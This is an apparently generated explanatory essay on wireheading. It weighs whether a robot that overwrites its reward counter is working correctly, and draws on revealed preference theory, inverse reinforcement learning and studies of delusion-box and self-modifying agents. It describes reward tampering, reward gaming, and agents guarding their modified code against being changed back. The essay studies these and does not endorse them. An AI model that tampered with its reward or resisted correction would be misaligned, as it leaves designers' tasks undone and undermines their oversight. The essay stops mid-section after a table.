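# Revealed preference as a test of whether a wireheading AI is working correctly

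## Wireheading and the question of correct functioning

In research on artificial intelligence, wireheading means taking control of the signal that measures success instead of achieving what the designers meant it to measure. For example, an AI wireheads if it overwrites its score to raise it and leaves the task undone. Designers call this a failure, but one argument against that judgment uses the economic idea of revealed preference. If an agent's preferences are whatever its choices reveal, then an AI that chooses to overwrite its score has got what it prefers, and a machine that gets what it prefers seems to be working correctly.

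The word "wireheading" comes from neuroscience by way of science fiction. In Larry Niven's 1969 novella *Death by Ecstasy*, people send current into the pleasure centre of their own brains, much as laboratory rats had done in the 1950s by pressing a bar. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) describes how the idea was extended to machines. Just as the rat's action stimulated its reward centre, a learning program can act on its own inputs in a way that increases the reward it observes. Hibbard calls this a precise analogy, but only for programs that have a reward signal. Applying the word to other kinds of agent is an extrapolation.

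AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles on AI safety, offers a picture. Imagine a counter in the agent's head that determines how satisfied the agent is with its situation. The agent is wireheaded if something reaches in and raises the counter directly, while its goals in the world remain unmet. (Some writers also use the word for an AI that drugs people into contentment. That is a worry about what happens to the people, and it has no bearing on whether an AI that wireheads itself is working correctly.)

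### Agents, rewards and utility functions

In this literature, an agent is anything that selects actions to influence its surroundings, such as an animal, a person, a robot, or a program. Much of the work on wireheading concerns reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring it a higher number, called the reward.

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, say that designers of a reinforcement learning system must build both an agent that is good at getting reward and a reward process that gives it suitable rewards. The reward process usually includes a mechanism that collects sensor data and a reward function, typically a computer program on a nearby machine, that turns the data into a number. The agent receives this number as its reward signal. The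 standard mathematics of the field assumes that designers can assign rewards so that collecting the most reward amounts to completing the task. Everitt and colleagues question this assumption because an agent that can influence the reward process can collect reward without doing the task.

A utility function is different from reward, although people often confuse the two. It gives each outcome a number, so that if an agent prefers A to B, u(A) is greater than u(B). For a plain ranking, only the order of the numbers matters, so 100, 8 and 0 represent the same ranking as 3, 2 and 1. The entry on preferences in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns readers to distinguish this notion from the older one of utility as a quantity of pleasure. A robot can therefore have a utility function without feeling anything. The ranking also need not concern rewards. One agent may rank outcomes by how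 clean the floor is, and another by what a counter reads.

### The cleaning robot

Suppose a firm builds a robot to clean an office, with an internal counter that records its reward. One morning the robot has a menu of three options.

| Option | Cleanliness produced | Counter reads |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 8 | 8 |
| Tamper | 0 | 100 |
| Idle | 0 | 0 |

To tamper is to write a new number straight into the counter. Suppose also that the robot predicts all six numbers correctly. Without that assumption, its choice would be hard to interpret. *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024) illustrates the problem with a diner named Sam, who mistakes wasabi for avocado cream and eats a whole spoonful. Anyone who concluded that Sam likes wasabi by the spoonful would predict Sam's next meal badly. The robot makes no such mistake, because it knows what each option will produce when it chooses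 to tamper.

Cleaning robots are a common example in the field, and not every one that misbehaves does so in this way. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) describes a robot that is rewarded for not seeing any mess and so might close its eyes. Another is rewarded for cleaning up messes and might make new ones to clean up. The paper also describes a designer who notices that a robot ordinarily cleans more the faster it uses bleach. If the designer rewarded the robot for using bleach, the robot could earn just as much reward by pouring the bleach down the drain.

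### Gaming the reward and tampering with it

The robot that makes messes is reward gaming, which means getting a high score through a flaw in the stated reward while leaving the scoring process intact. Its counter still adds a point for each mess removed, as the designers specified, but they chose the wrong thing to reward. The robot in the table is reward tampering, which means getting a high score by altering the scoring process or its inputs.

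Gaming has a fairly exact anatomy. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) works through a household robot with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen to clean. The designers steer it by a simplified reward, a proxy, under which cleaning the attic scores 1 and cleaning the bedroom and kitchen together scores 0. By the true reward the attic is worth 1 and the other two rooms together are worth 2. A robot that follows the proxy will choose the attic over the other two rooms, and the house is worse off for it. In this setting the paper counts the pair of rewards as hackable exactly when there are two sets of rooms, S₁ and S₂, that they rank in opposite orders:

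J_true(S₁) > J_true(S₂) and J_proxy(S₁) < J_proxy(S₂),

where J stands for the total reward from cleaning a set of rooms.

In the same test of the office robot, the designers' rule awards one point for each unit of cleanliness. It gives 8 to cleaning, 0 to tampering and 0 to idling. The designers would rank the three the same way, so there is no reversal and no flaw in the rule for the robot to exploit. The robot still ends the morning with 100 on its counter because it bypassed the rule by tampering, which better wording would not have prevented.

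Gaming and tampering call for different remedies. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), which draws the same distinction, treats gaming as a problem that designers can in principle solve by making the reward more accurate. To illustrate gaming, it reproduces an experiment with Atari games in which researchers trained an agent against a learned reward model that they had stopped updating. The score assigned by the model climbed while the real game score collapsed. A more accurate reward may not help against tampering, and designers may instead have to protect the software, hardware and human feedback that the reward depends on. An agent might interfere with the feedback, the observations that feed the reward calculation, the code that performs it, or the machine register that holds the result, as the office robot does.

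"Reward hacking" usually covers both gaming and tampering, but some writers use it for only one of them, which causes much confusion. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) treats wireheading as the part of reward hacking in which the agent interferes with how rewards are computed or observed. A robot that writes 100 into its own counter clearly fits that description, but the boundary with gaming isn't always sharp. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments, classifies a case in which the agent modifies its own observations as gaming. Everitt and colleagues count inappropriate influence on what the reward function receives as tampering, which would include the robot that shuts its eyes. Manipulation of people is even harder to classify. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) deals with language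 models that manipulate users into giving good ratings. An earlier name for this was "feedback tampering". The paper prefers "feedback gaming", on the grounds that the models exploit a flaw in how users rate and do not change the users themselves, though it concedes that the mathematics permits either description.

### Two verdicts on the robot

So the robot has tampered, the counter reads 100 and the floor is dirty. Is the robot working correctly?

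The choice-based verdict is that the robot is working correctly. It could have cleaned but chose to tamper, which shows that it prefers tampering, and it got what it prefers. The purpose-based verdict is that the robot has failed, because the firm built it to clean and it has cleaned nothing.

The two sides agree on every number in the table but disagree about the specification, the description of what the system should do. A system malfunctions when it fails to meet its specification. One side bases the specification on the robot's own preferences, while the other bases it on the designers' purpose.

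The choice-based verdict rests on revealed preference, which Da Silva and Bonini (2026), in *Revealed Preference and Order Representation*, present as a way of inferring preferences from observed choices instead of taking them as given. A shopper who buys one basket of goods when another was also affordable has revealed a preference for the first. Economists also require choices to meet consistency conditions before they infer a full ranking. According to Beck, the programme began in 1938 with the economist Paul Samuelson, who wanted to rid economics of unobservable quantities. Beck distinguishes the claim that economists should use only data about choices as evidence from the claim that preferences are nothing more than patterns in choice. If the second claim is right, the robot cannot have preferred a clean floor all along and acted against that preference, because it has no preferences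 apart from the patterns in its choices. Beck and most philosophers of economics have rejected this second claim, though economists have been more sympathetic to it.

People find the choice-based verdict tempting partly because nothing in the robot broke. It predicted the results of three actions, compared them and took the one with the highest reading, and its motors and memory worked properly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, makes the general point that such a system optimises the reward its designers implemented, not what they intended. Someone who complains that the robot ignored their intent can therefore seem to be expecting it to guess what they wanted, which it was not built to do.

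The field's vocabulary also encourages the view that a reward count of 100 is simply better than a count of 8. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) describes as a dogma the reward hypothesis, a widespread assumption that we can think of all goals and purposes as the maximisation of a reward signal. But the hypothesis is about how to express a goal. It does not follow that the number in a particular robot's counter, however it got there, expresses the goal for which someone built the robot.

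Revealed preference also appeals because it relies on observable behaviour. An observer can watch the robot choose but cannot easily look inside it for a wish to clean, and economists have been in much the same position with shoppers. Beck reports the lack of other data as the largest motive behind revealed preference theory. If preferences simply are patterns of choice, the economist has one fewer inference to get wrong. Beck replies that a safer inference is worth little if its result cannot serve the purpose it was wanted for. Here the purpose is to decide whether the robot works, and it is far from obvious that a ranking inferred from the robot's own behaviour can do that.

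An office manager who saw the floor would conclude that the robot was not working correctly, and this purpose-based verdict is also the usual view among researchers. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, surveyed proposed remedies in 2013 and concluded that wireheading remained an unsolved problem for sufficiently capable self-improving machines, a description that implies a fault. Yet researchers who hold this view often accept much of the opposing case. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) attributes the problem to the incentives of reinforcement learning itself, which give an agent reason to shortcut its reward sensor. On that account, the part of the robot that pursues reward worked very well, and the fault lay in a reward process that the robot could tamper with.

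Part of the difficulty is that "what the robot is after" can mean at least four things. The intended objective is what the designers want the robot to achieve, a clean office. The stated reward is the rule they wrote for scoring it, one point for each unit of cleanliness. The reward signal is the number the robot receives from its counter, which is 100 after the tampering even though the stated reward for that morning is 0. The learned goal is whatever training has left the robot pursuing, which might be high readings, clean floors or something nobody had in mind.

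An observer who reasons backwards from behaviour arrives at another description, the reward that the robot *seems* to be maximising. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* uses the term "reward-result gap" for the difference between that apparent reward and the one the designers supplied, and lists ordinary causes, including too little exploration and training that stalls early. A robot can therefore behave as if it had a goal that no one gave it, even when its designers got the reward right.

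## How a preference is read from choices

Reading a preference from a choice assumes that the agent has a ranking and chooses by it. Economists test this assumption by checking whether the agent's choices are consistent. Their oldest test, now called the weak axiom of revealed preference, comes from Samuelson's 1938 work and forbids direct reversals. If a shopper buys one basket when she could afford another, she must not buy the second on a day when she can again afford both.

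### Tests of consistency

Suppose apples cost £1 each and loaves £2, and a shopper spends £10 on 2 apples and 4 loaves. A week later the prices have swapped, and the shopper spends £10 on 4 apples and 2 loaves. In each week, the other week's basket would have cost only £8. The first purchase implies that the shopper prefers the basket with more bread, and the second implies the opposite. If the shopper prefers more food to less, no single ranking fits both purchases, because each time the shopper could have bought the other basket and spent the remaining £2 on more food.

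Comparing purchases two at a time misses some inconsistencies. A robot might clean when it can only clean or idle, idle when it can only idle or tamper, and tamper when it can only tamper or clean. It never directly reverses a choice, yet its preferences run in a circle. Da Silva and Bonini warn that choices can avoid direct reversals in this way and still fail to support a single ordering. The generalized axiom of revealed preference rules out circles of any length. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, write x R y when a shopper bought x although y cost no more, and x P y when the shopper bought x although y cost strictly less. Purchases satisfy the axiom if they contain no chain

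x₁ R x₂ R … R xₖ with xₖ P x₁.

A shopper who maximises a utility function that rises with quantity can never produce such a chain, since it would make the utility of x₁ greater than itself. In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved the less obvious converse. If a finite set of purchases satisfies the axiom, then some continuous, strictly increasing utility function fits all of them. The proof builds one. For each purchase t, made at prices pₜ, it finds a number uₜ and a positive number λₜ such that every other purchase s obeys

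uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(xₛ − xₜ).

Here uₜ is the utility of the basket bought, and λₜ acts as the utility of an extra pound at the time. The inequality limits how much better another basket can be, given how much more it would have cost. The utility of any basket x is the lowest value of uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(x − xₜ) across all the purchases. Finding uₜ and λₜ is a linear programming problem, so a computer can run the test quickly.

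Afriat's theorem has testable content only because it requires the utility function to be strictly increasing, which rules out a shopper who is indifferent between all baskets. As Dziewulski and colleagues point out, a utility function that gives every basket the same number fits any purchases, because such a shopper can buy anything.

The same idea applies to the office robot, which chooses from menus without prices. Setting ties aside, an observer ranks the chosen option above everything else on the menu, then checks whether the rankings form a circle, such as A above B, B above C, and C above A.

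| Menu | Robot's choice |
|---|---|
| Clean, Tamper, Idle | Tamper |
| Clean, Tamper | Tamper |
| Clean, Idle | Clean |

The robot's three choices are consistent, since a utility function that assigns 2 to tampering, 1 to cleaning and 0 to idling fits all of them. The observer can rank cleaning above idling only because the last menu left out tampering, which the robot chose every other time. The robot therefore passes the test, and a defender of the choice-based verdict can fairly claim that it has a coherent ranking with tampering at the top. But a robot that cleaned at every opportunity would also pass, as would one that always idled, because the test requires only consistent choices and doesn't limit what an agent may prefer.

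### What the choice to tamper shows

The ranking compares packages: 8 units of cleanliness with a reading of 8, against a reading of 100 alone. To find out how much the robot cares about each ingredient, suppose that its utility is

U = a × cleanliness + b × counter reading,

with both weights positive. Cleaning is then worth 8a + 8b and tampering is worth 100b. If the robot tampers,

100b > 8a + 8b, so 92b > 8a, and therefore a < 11.5b.

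That is all the choice shows, so the robot may still value a unit of cleanliness far more than a point on the counter. If a = 11 and b = 1, it values a unit of cleanliness eleven times as much as a point, but it will still leave the floor dirty because cleaning is worth 96 and tampering is worth 100. Similarly, someone who takes a hundred £1 coins over eight £10 notes may still value a note more than a coin. The rest of the table adds no information, because any robot with positive weights would choose either cleaning or tampering over idling.

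Engineers could learn more from a menu that separates cleanliness from the counter reading. Suppose the robot must choose between 8 units of cleanliness with no counter reading, worth 8a, and a reading of 8 with no cleaning, worth 8b. If it takes the reading, a is less than b, but if it cleans, a is greater than b, and the earlier choice then puts a between b and 11.5b. Both kinds of robot would make the same choice on the original menu, so an observer who saw only that choice would say that either one "prefers to tamper".

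The engineers could also raise the reading on offer until the robot switches. If it cleans when offered a reading of 39 but takes a reading of 41, then 8a is close to 40b, so a is about 5b. They can learn only the ratio of a to b this way, because doubling both weights would leave every choice unchanged.

The result also depends on the utility function the observer assumes. Suppose the observer assumes that readings above 50 are worth no more to the robot than a reading of 50. Tampering is then worth 50b, and the choice to tamper shows that a < 5.25b. The upper limit on a/b has fallen by more than half, although the robot's behaviour is the same as before.

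### Beliefs, means and ends

These calculations also assume that the robot predicts every number in its table correctly. Suppose a robot has a = 20 and b = 1, so that cleaning is really worth 168 to it and tampering only 100. Suppose also that it wrongly believes its water tank is almost empty, so that cleaning would yield just 2 units of cleanliness and a reading of 2. It then expects a value of only 42 from cleaning, so it tampers. An observer who assumes its beliefs are correct will conclude that a is less than 11.5, although a is 20.

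The philosopher Daniel Hausman has pressed this objection to revealed preference theory. Choices come from preferences and beliefs together, so an observer can read off the preferences only after settling the beliefs. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, makes a related point about expected utility theory, in which an agent weighs the utility of each possible result by how likely it thinks that result is:

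EU(act) = Σ Cr(s) × U(result of the act in s).

The sum is over the possible states of the world s, and Cr(s) is the agent's degree of belief in s. An observer sees only which act the agent chose. If both Cr and U are free to vary, the observer can explain the same act by changing either.

An agent with correct beliefs may still choose something either as an end or as a means to something else. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who picks vegetables over ice cream while an AI assistant watches. She may like the taste of vegetables, or she may dislike it and eat them for her health, in which case a healthier ice cream would please her more than another plate of vegetables. The office robot's choices can be ambiguous in the same way. If it expects the firm to scrap machines with low readings, it might choose a reading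 of 8 over 8 units of cleanliness so that it can go on cleaning next month. Even its choice from the separating menu would then be misleading evidence of what it values as an end.

A common way to learn a reward function is to show people pairs of short episodes, ask which they prefer, and assume that they judge each episode only by the reward inside it. But people often also consider where an episode leads. Marklund and colleagues model people who do this and show that, with unlimited comparisons of single steps, the method learns the long-run value of each state instead of its reward.

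The paper then gives an example with three states. A common state has a reward of 0, a stepping stone has a reward of −1, and a goal has a large reward, M. An agent that tries to leave the common state succeeds with a small probability ε at each step. It must pass through the stepping stone to reach the goal, and afterwards it returns to the common state. The best policy is to keep moving. But the stepping stone has a high long-run value because the goal comes next, so the learned reward for being there is high. An agent that maximises the learned reward stays on the stepping stone forever and earns −1 at every step, the worst possible average. This happens whenever M exceeds (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²), which is barely more than 1 when ε is small. The example is artificial, and the paper leaves a theorem for more realistic environments to future work. It shows that an observer can explain every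 choice and still recover a reward that leads to the worst possible behaviour.

### Inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning is machine learning's version of the economists' inference. It reverses the usual problem by starting with the behaviour and searching for the reward. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, proposed it as a way for machines to acquire skills from experts and for scientists to work out what reward a natural system is optimising. They assume the observed behaviour is optimal and begin by characterising every reward function that would make it so.

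That set always contains more than one member. It includes a reward of zero everywhere, since every policy (a rule that gives an action for each situation) is optimal when no action earns a reward. In a university lecture on the method, Martin describes heuristics for ruling out such uninformative answers. One is to choose the reward that makes the gap between the best and second-best actions as wide as possible.

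If the office robot's weights are scaled so that a + b = 1, the gap between tampering and cleaning, 92b − 8a, is widest when a = 0 and b = 1. This heuristic would therefore lead us to conclude that the robot cares only about its counter. But a robot with a = 0.9 and b = 0.1 would also tamper, because tampering would be worth 10 to it and cleaning only 8. The robot's behaviour fits both sets of weights, so the choice between them comes from the heuristic.

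Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out how much ambiguity remains with different kinds of data, even when the data are unlimited. One source of it is a change called potential shaping. Give each state s a number Φ(s), and replace the reward for moving from s to s′ with

R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

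where a is now the action taken and γ is the discount that makes later rewards count for less. The robot receives a bonus on entering a state and pays it back on leaving. Over a whole run these amounts cancel, except for one fixed by the starting state, which no action can change. The same policies stay optimal, so no amount of watching an optimal robot could distinguish the old reward from the new one.

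This ambiguity is often harmless. If engineers want the learned reward only to produce good behaviour in the same environment, any reward with the same optimal policies will do. But if the environment changes, rewards that led to the same behaviour before can lead to different behaviour. Suppose that tampering raises the reading half the time and sets off an alarm the other half. One reward function gives 100 for a raised reading and 0 for an alarm, while another gives 0 for a raised reading and 100 for an alarm. Tampering is worth 50 on average under both, so both lead to the same behaviour. If the alarm is removed and tampering always raises the reading, tampering is worth 100 under the first function and 0 under the second.

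Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. For a very broad class of data sources, the learned reward can imply almost anything about the actions whose results differ in the new environment. The proof assumes that rewards depend on how an action turns out. If rewards depend only on the situation and the action, this particular ambiguity disappears.

Oddly, an agent that makes mistakes can reveal more than one that never does. An agent that always takes the better of two options reveals only their order. But suppose that it errs more often when the options are close in value, and that its chance of choosing X over Y is

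exp(βU(X)) / (exp(βU(X)) + exp(βU(Y))),

where a higher β means fewer errors. A robot that tampers on 73 mornings in 100 and cleans on the other 27 then shows that β times the difference in utility is about 1. The frequencies carry information about how much better one option is, which perfect choices would have hidden. This works only if the observer has the right formula for the errors, and real agents may not follow it.

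### Preferences and irrationality

An agent's preferences are much harder to infer when the observer does not know how the agent makes its mistakes. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) considers an observer who knows an agent's entire policy π and exactly how its environment works. The paper splits the agent into a reward function R and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy and contains all of the agent's rationality and biases. The observer tries to find a pair (p, R) for which p(R) = π.

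Any reward function can be paired with a planner that produces π, because a planner can produce π whatever reward function it receives. The office robot's reward function might reward clean floors, penalize them or ignore them, and in each case some planner would have the robot tamper every morning.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that we can't rule out such planners as contrived by looking for the simplest explanation, because simplicity favours the wrong answers. They measure a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest program that generates it. Applying the planner to the reward produces π, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than π. Three pairs come close to this minimum, because a short program can construct each of them from π.

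| Planner | Reward function | The office robot on this account |
|---|---|---|
| Produces π whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Wants nothing and is simply built to tamper |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever π does, 0 for anything else | Wants to do exactly what it does |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever π does, 0 for anything else | Dislikes whatever it does and does it anyway |

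A sensible explanation of the choices can also be altered by reversing the sign of the reward and having the planner reverse it back before planning. The policy stays the same, and the description is hardly longer. A robot that seeks high readings and plans well therefore makes the same choices as one that seeks low readings and plans as badly as possible. Observing the two in more environments may not distinguish them, because the perverse planner can cancel the reversed reward in each one.

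The explanation most people would accept is probably more complex than any of the three in the table. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this but don't prove it. A reasonable account of a human would have to include the size of every bias, and they cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A proper description of that bias would have to explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The argument also depends on the programming language used to measure complexity. Someone could devise a language that gave the sensible explanation the shortest description, but they would already need to know that explanation.

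People still judge one another's preferences, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share normative assumptions, which are beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and that these beliefs did not come from observation alone. Revealed preference theory makes one such assumption, that the agent chooses rationally. Armstrong and Mindermann consider this an approximation that is often acceptable, but add that someone who fails to reach an achievable goal did not necessarily want to fail.

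Defenders of the choice-based verdict wanted to infer the robot's preferences from its behaviour without assuming anything about what the robot was for. But they can say that it prefers to tamper only if they assume that its planning is sound. This is a serious difficulty, because whether everything in the robot is working as it should is part of what the verdict was supposed to settle.

### The utility function that fits everything

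The economist Amartya Sen argued in 1993 that choices alone cannot show that an agent lacks coherent preferences. A dinner guest might decline the last apple in the bowl but take one when there are two. The second apple seems to reverse the guest's preference between an apple and nothing, until one learns that the guest thinks it rude to take the last one. Similarly, a robot might tamper when it can only clean or tamper, but clean when it can also report a fault in the counter. These choices break the consistency rules for menus, but they are reasonable if the robot took the extra option as a sign that someone was checking the counter.

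An observer can make any inconsistency in an agent's choices disappear by describing the options in more detail. Bales imagines an agent that pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to swap the carrot for an apple. It ends up with an apple again and is three pence poorer. But if "an apple at time 3" is a different outcome from "an apple at time 1", the agent may have wanted different things at different times, and a utility function fits all three trades.

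This method can produce a utility function for any behaviour by giving 1 to each thing the agent did and 0 to everything it might have done instead. Armstrong and Mindermann's second pair uses the same device. The office robot tampered, so tampering gets 1 while cleaning and idling get 0. If the robot had instead cleaned or rolled down the stairs, that action would have got the 1. Bales concludes that we cannot predict anything about what an agent will do from knowing only that it acts as if it maximises expected utility.

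Bales's remedy is to restrict the utility functions and beliefs that an observer may attribute to the agent. The restrictions might come from knowledge of how developers train AI systems, or from an expectation that successful agents will have fairly simple utility functions. Armstrong and Mindermann's result casts some doubt on the appeal to simplicity. However, they let the planner vary along with the reward, whereas Bales is discussing agents that already act as if they maximise expected utility. Either way, the observer needs substantive knowledge of the agent before inferring anything from its choices. Bales considers this a serious drawback because he is trying to predict systems that nobody has built yet.

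### Inference that depends on assumptions

Economists could reply that they never expected choices alone to determine a preference. Every measurement relies on some background theory, and an inference can be useful even if it leaves much undetermined. Armstrong and Mindermann themselves say that current inverse reinforcement learning methods can perform well on many well-specified problems. Skalse and colleagues find that combining data sources that are ambiguous in different ways reduces the overall ambiguity, and suggest that data from several environments could reduce it further.

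An observer can predict whether the office robot will tamper tomorrow without knowing a or b, provided the menu and the six numbers stay the same, because every pair of weights that fits its past behaviour gives the same answer. The weights matter when the office changes. Suppose that after a party the floor is much dirtier, so that cleaning would produce 12 units of cleanliness and a reading of 12. Cleaning is now worth 12a + 12b, and the robot will tamper only if a is less than about 7.3b. A robot with a = 11b will clean, although it tampered on every ordinary morning, while a robot with a = 5b will go on tampering.

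These two robots would have made the same choices from the original menu, but different ones in the test with rising readings. An engineer who had found that the choice switched at a reading of about 40 could predict that this robot would leave the mess where it was. The prediction assumes that the robot foresees the results of its actions, plans competently, values readings for their own sake and adds its two concerns together as in the formula. An engineer can check some of this by inspecting the robot's code and training, but someone who holds that preferences are only patterns in choice cannot count the findings as part of what the robot prefers.

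## Which agent designs choose to wirehead

An engineer who knows what an agent computes can derive its choices from its design, the reverse of what an observer does. Several theorists have done this for tampering and found that agents with the same opportunity to tamper choose differently depending on how they value outcomes.

The simplest case is an agent that maximises expected reward. In Everitt and Hutter's definition, it takes the action a with the highest value of

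V(a) = Σ B(s | a) × B(r | s) × r.

The sum runs over all states s and rewards r. B(s | a) is the probability the agent gives to reaching state s by action a, and B(r | s) is the probability it gives to receiving reward r in that state. V(a) is therefore the average reward the agent expects, which cannot exceed the largest reward available. If tampering is certain to deliver that largest reward, it has the highest possible value, and any action that might deliver less has a lower value. For the office robot, tampering has a value of 100 and cleaning has a value of 8.

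Now suppose the agent values the state itself:

V(a) = Σ B(s | a) × u(s).

If u counts units of cleanliness, cleaning is worth 8 and tampering 0, so the robot cleans. Its menu and beliefs are the same as before, so it still expects the counter to read 100 after tampering, but u no longer depends on that reading.

### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) asked which kinds of agent would deceive themselves if they could. They imagined a delusion box, a device that sits between an agent and its surroundings. Each of the agent's actions has two parts, one that acts on the world and one that programs the box. When the world produces an observation o, the agent receives d(o), where d is the program it has chosen. The initial program passes observations through unchanged.

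Their agents are variants of AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent proposed by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every computable account of its surroundings, gives simpler accounts more weight, and takes the action with the best expected future. No real computer could run AIXI, but it is useful here because nobody can blame its choices on poor reasoning.

| Agent | What gives it utility | Does it use the box? |
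|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The reward in its latest observation | Yes, to show itself the maximum reward |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that meet a goal, the sooner the better | Yes, if faking them is quicker |
| Prediction-seeking | Predicting its next observation correctly | Yes, to show itself something predictable |
| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out as many accounts of the world as it can | Not consistently |

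The reward-seeking agent has to consider whether the box exists at all. Let p be the probability it gives to this, and let r̄ be the average reward it expects from honest work, on a scale where the maximum is 1. Using the box is worth at least p. Leaving it alone is worth at most p × r̄ + (1 − p), if we generously assume that honest work would earn full reward in a world without a box. The agent will therefore use the box no later than when

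p > 1 / (2 − r̄).

The threshold is about 0.52 if honest work earns 0.08 of the maximum, as cleaning does for the office robot, and about 0.91 if it earns 0.9. An agent that already does well has less to gain, so it may wait until it is surer of the box.

For the goal-seeking agent, utility halves with each step of delay. Suppose it could achieve real success in five steps, or fake it in two by using a box that may not exist. Real success has a utility of 1/32, and faked success has a utility of 1/4 if the box exists, so the agent will try to use the box if it thinks the probability that the box exists is greater than 1/8.

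The knowledge-seeking agent gains little from the box because it would see only what it had put there and learn nothing about the world outside. Ring and Orseau conclude that this design may suit a general AI best. However, their result concerns an ideal version of the agent that already knows its environment, and they argue for it without fully proving it. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, objects that the design is also very specialised. For example, a firm could not rely on such an agent to clean its office, because the agent seeks only knowledge.

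Three of the four agents use the box, each for a different reason. An observer who saw only that an agent had used it could not tell which of the three it was, although the program the agent gave the box would be a strong clue. Ring and Orseau also consider environments that can rewrite the agent's code. Once the box guarantees full reward, the reward-seeking agent only has to keep its code from being changed. They argue that, in a simplified version of this case, the best reward-seeking agent behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is to survive, so even the program would not help an observer tell them apart.

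They also anticipate the verdict that a test based on the agent's choices would give. They write that an agent that reprograms its reward hardware is, from its own perspective, "just doing its job", but that it probably fails to do the task its designers wanted.

### The AIXIjs demonstration

In *AIXIjs*, Aslanides (2017) built scaled-down versions of these ideal agents that run in a web browser. An agent searches a maze for a tile that dispenses reward. In the standard 10-by-10 maze, the tile does so 75% of the time. For the wireheading demonstration, Aslanides added a tile that lets the agent modify its own sensors. Once it does, every observation carries a reward of about 10¹⁶, the largest whole number that JavaScript can safely handle.

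The agent plans six steps ahead. It first explores normally, looking for the dispenser. When the tampering tile comes within six steps, it abandons the search and goes straight to the tile. After that, every action brings the same enormous reward, so the agent has no incentive to do anything useful.

This is more an illustration than a test, because Aslanides set up the maze so that tampering would yield more reward, and says that wireheading is almost by definition rational for a reward maximiser. Still, someone who had watched only the agent's early moves would have inferred a preference for finding the dispenser and predicted its later moves badly. Its utility function stayed the same throughout, and its behaviour changed because a better option came within range.

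### Utility computed from a model of the world

The agents that use the delusion box all compute utility from their observations, so they can raise their utility by changing what they observe. Hibbard instead proposed an agent that first learns a model of its surroundings from its actions and observations, then assigns utility to the state of affairs in the model. This agent uses its observations only as evidence about its surroundings. Hibbard compares this to his concern for his dogs, who are out of sight while he writes. He judges from his mental picture of the house that they are resting in the kitchen, and he would avoid any delusion that stopped him from knowing how they were.

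One of his examples puts numbers on this. An agent earns 1 whenever it correctly guesses the next position of what amounts to a hidden switch, and 0 otherwise. The switch keeps its position for four steps and then takes a new one at random. An agent that watches the switch will be right on three steps out of four, and on half of the remaining ones, so it earns

0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.875

per step on average. The agent can also overwrite what it sees. If it does, it loses track of the switch and is right only half the time, which earns it 0.5, so it leaves its observations alone. But suppose that Hibbard had defined success as a match between the guess and the *observation*. The agent could then have overwritten each observation to agree with its guess, and earned 1 every time.

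Hibbard supports the approach with two worked examples but acknowledges that he has no proof for a broad class of agents. His argument also depends on the agent needing new observations, since in a perfectly predictable world an agent with an accurate model would lose nothing by ceasing to observe. In practice, designers must also specify what the agent should value before it has learned its model. If they tell it to value the health of John Smith, nothing in the learned model may match their description. The model must also be accurate, although Hibbard replies in his later paper that an agent with a bad model has simpler problems than wireheading, such as mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer.

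Everitt and Hutter point out that an agent can have an accurate model of the world and still assign high utility to a state in which its counter reads 100, because sensors and counters are part of the world. Such an agent would tamper with the counter without being deceived. To remove the incentive, the utility function must not depend on the state of the reward machinery. For the office robot, whose utility was a × cleanliness + b × counter reading, this means setting b to zero.

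### Agents that can rewrite their own goals

An agent that starts with a suitable utility function might replace it. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) describes a chess program that enters its moves through a text interface. The program discovers that the interface also accepts a command to change its utility function to one that always returns 1. After that, it has no reason to play chess and only has to make sure that nobody changes the function back.

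Whether an agent would enter the command depends on how it values the future. A hedonistic agent scores later events by whatever utility function it will have at the time. An ignorant agent scores them by its current function, but doesn't foresee that the modification will change its behaviour. A realistic agent also uses its current function, but does foresee this change.

Suppose an office robot values only cleanliness and expects to produce 8 units of it on each of five mornings. Before it starts, it can install a utility function that gives 100 every morning whatever happens. If it did, it would spend the week idle.

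| How the robot values the week | Keep the current function | Install the new one |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 40 | 500 |
| Ignorant | 40 | 40 |
| Realistic | 40 | 0 |

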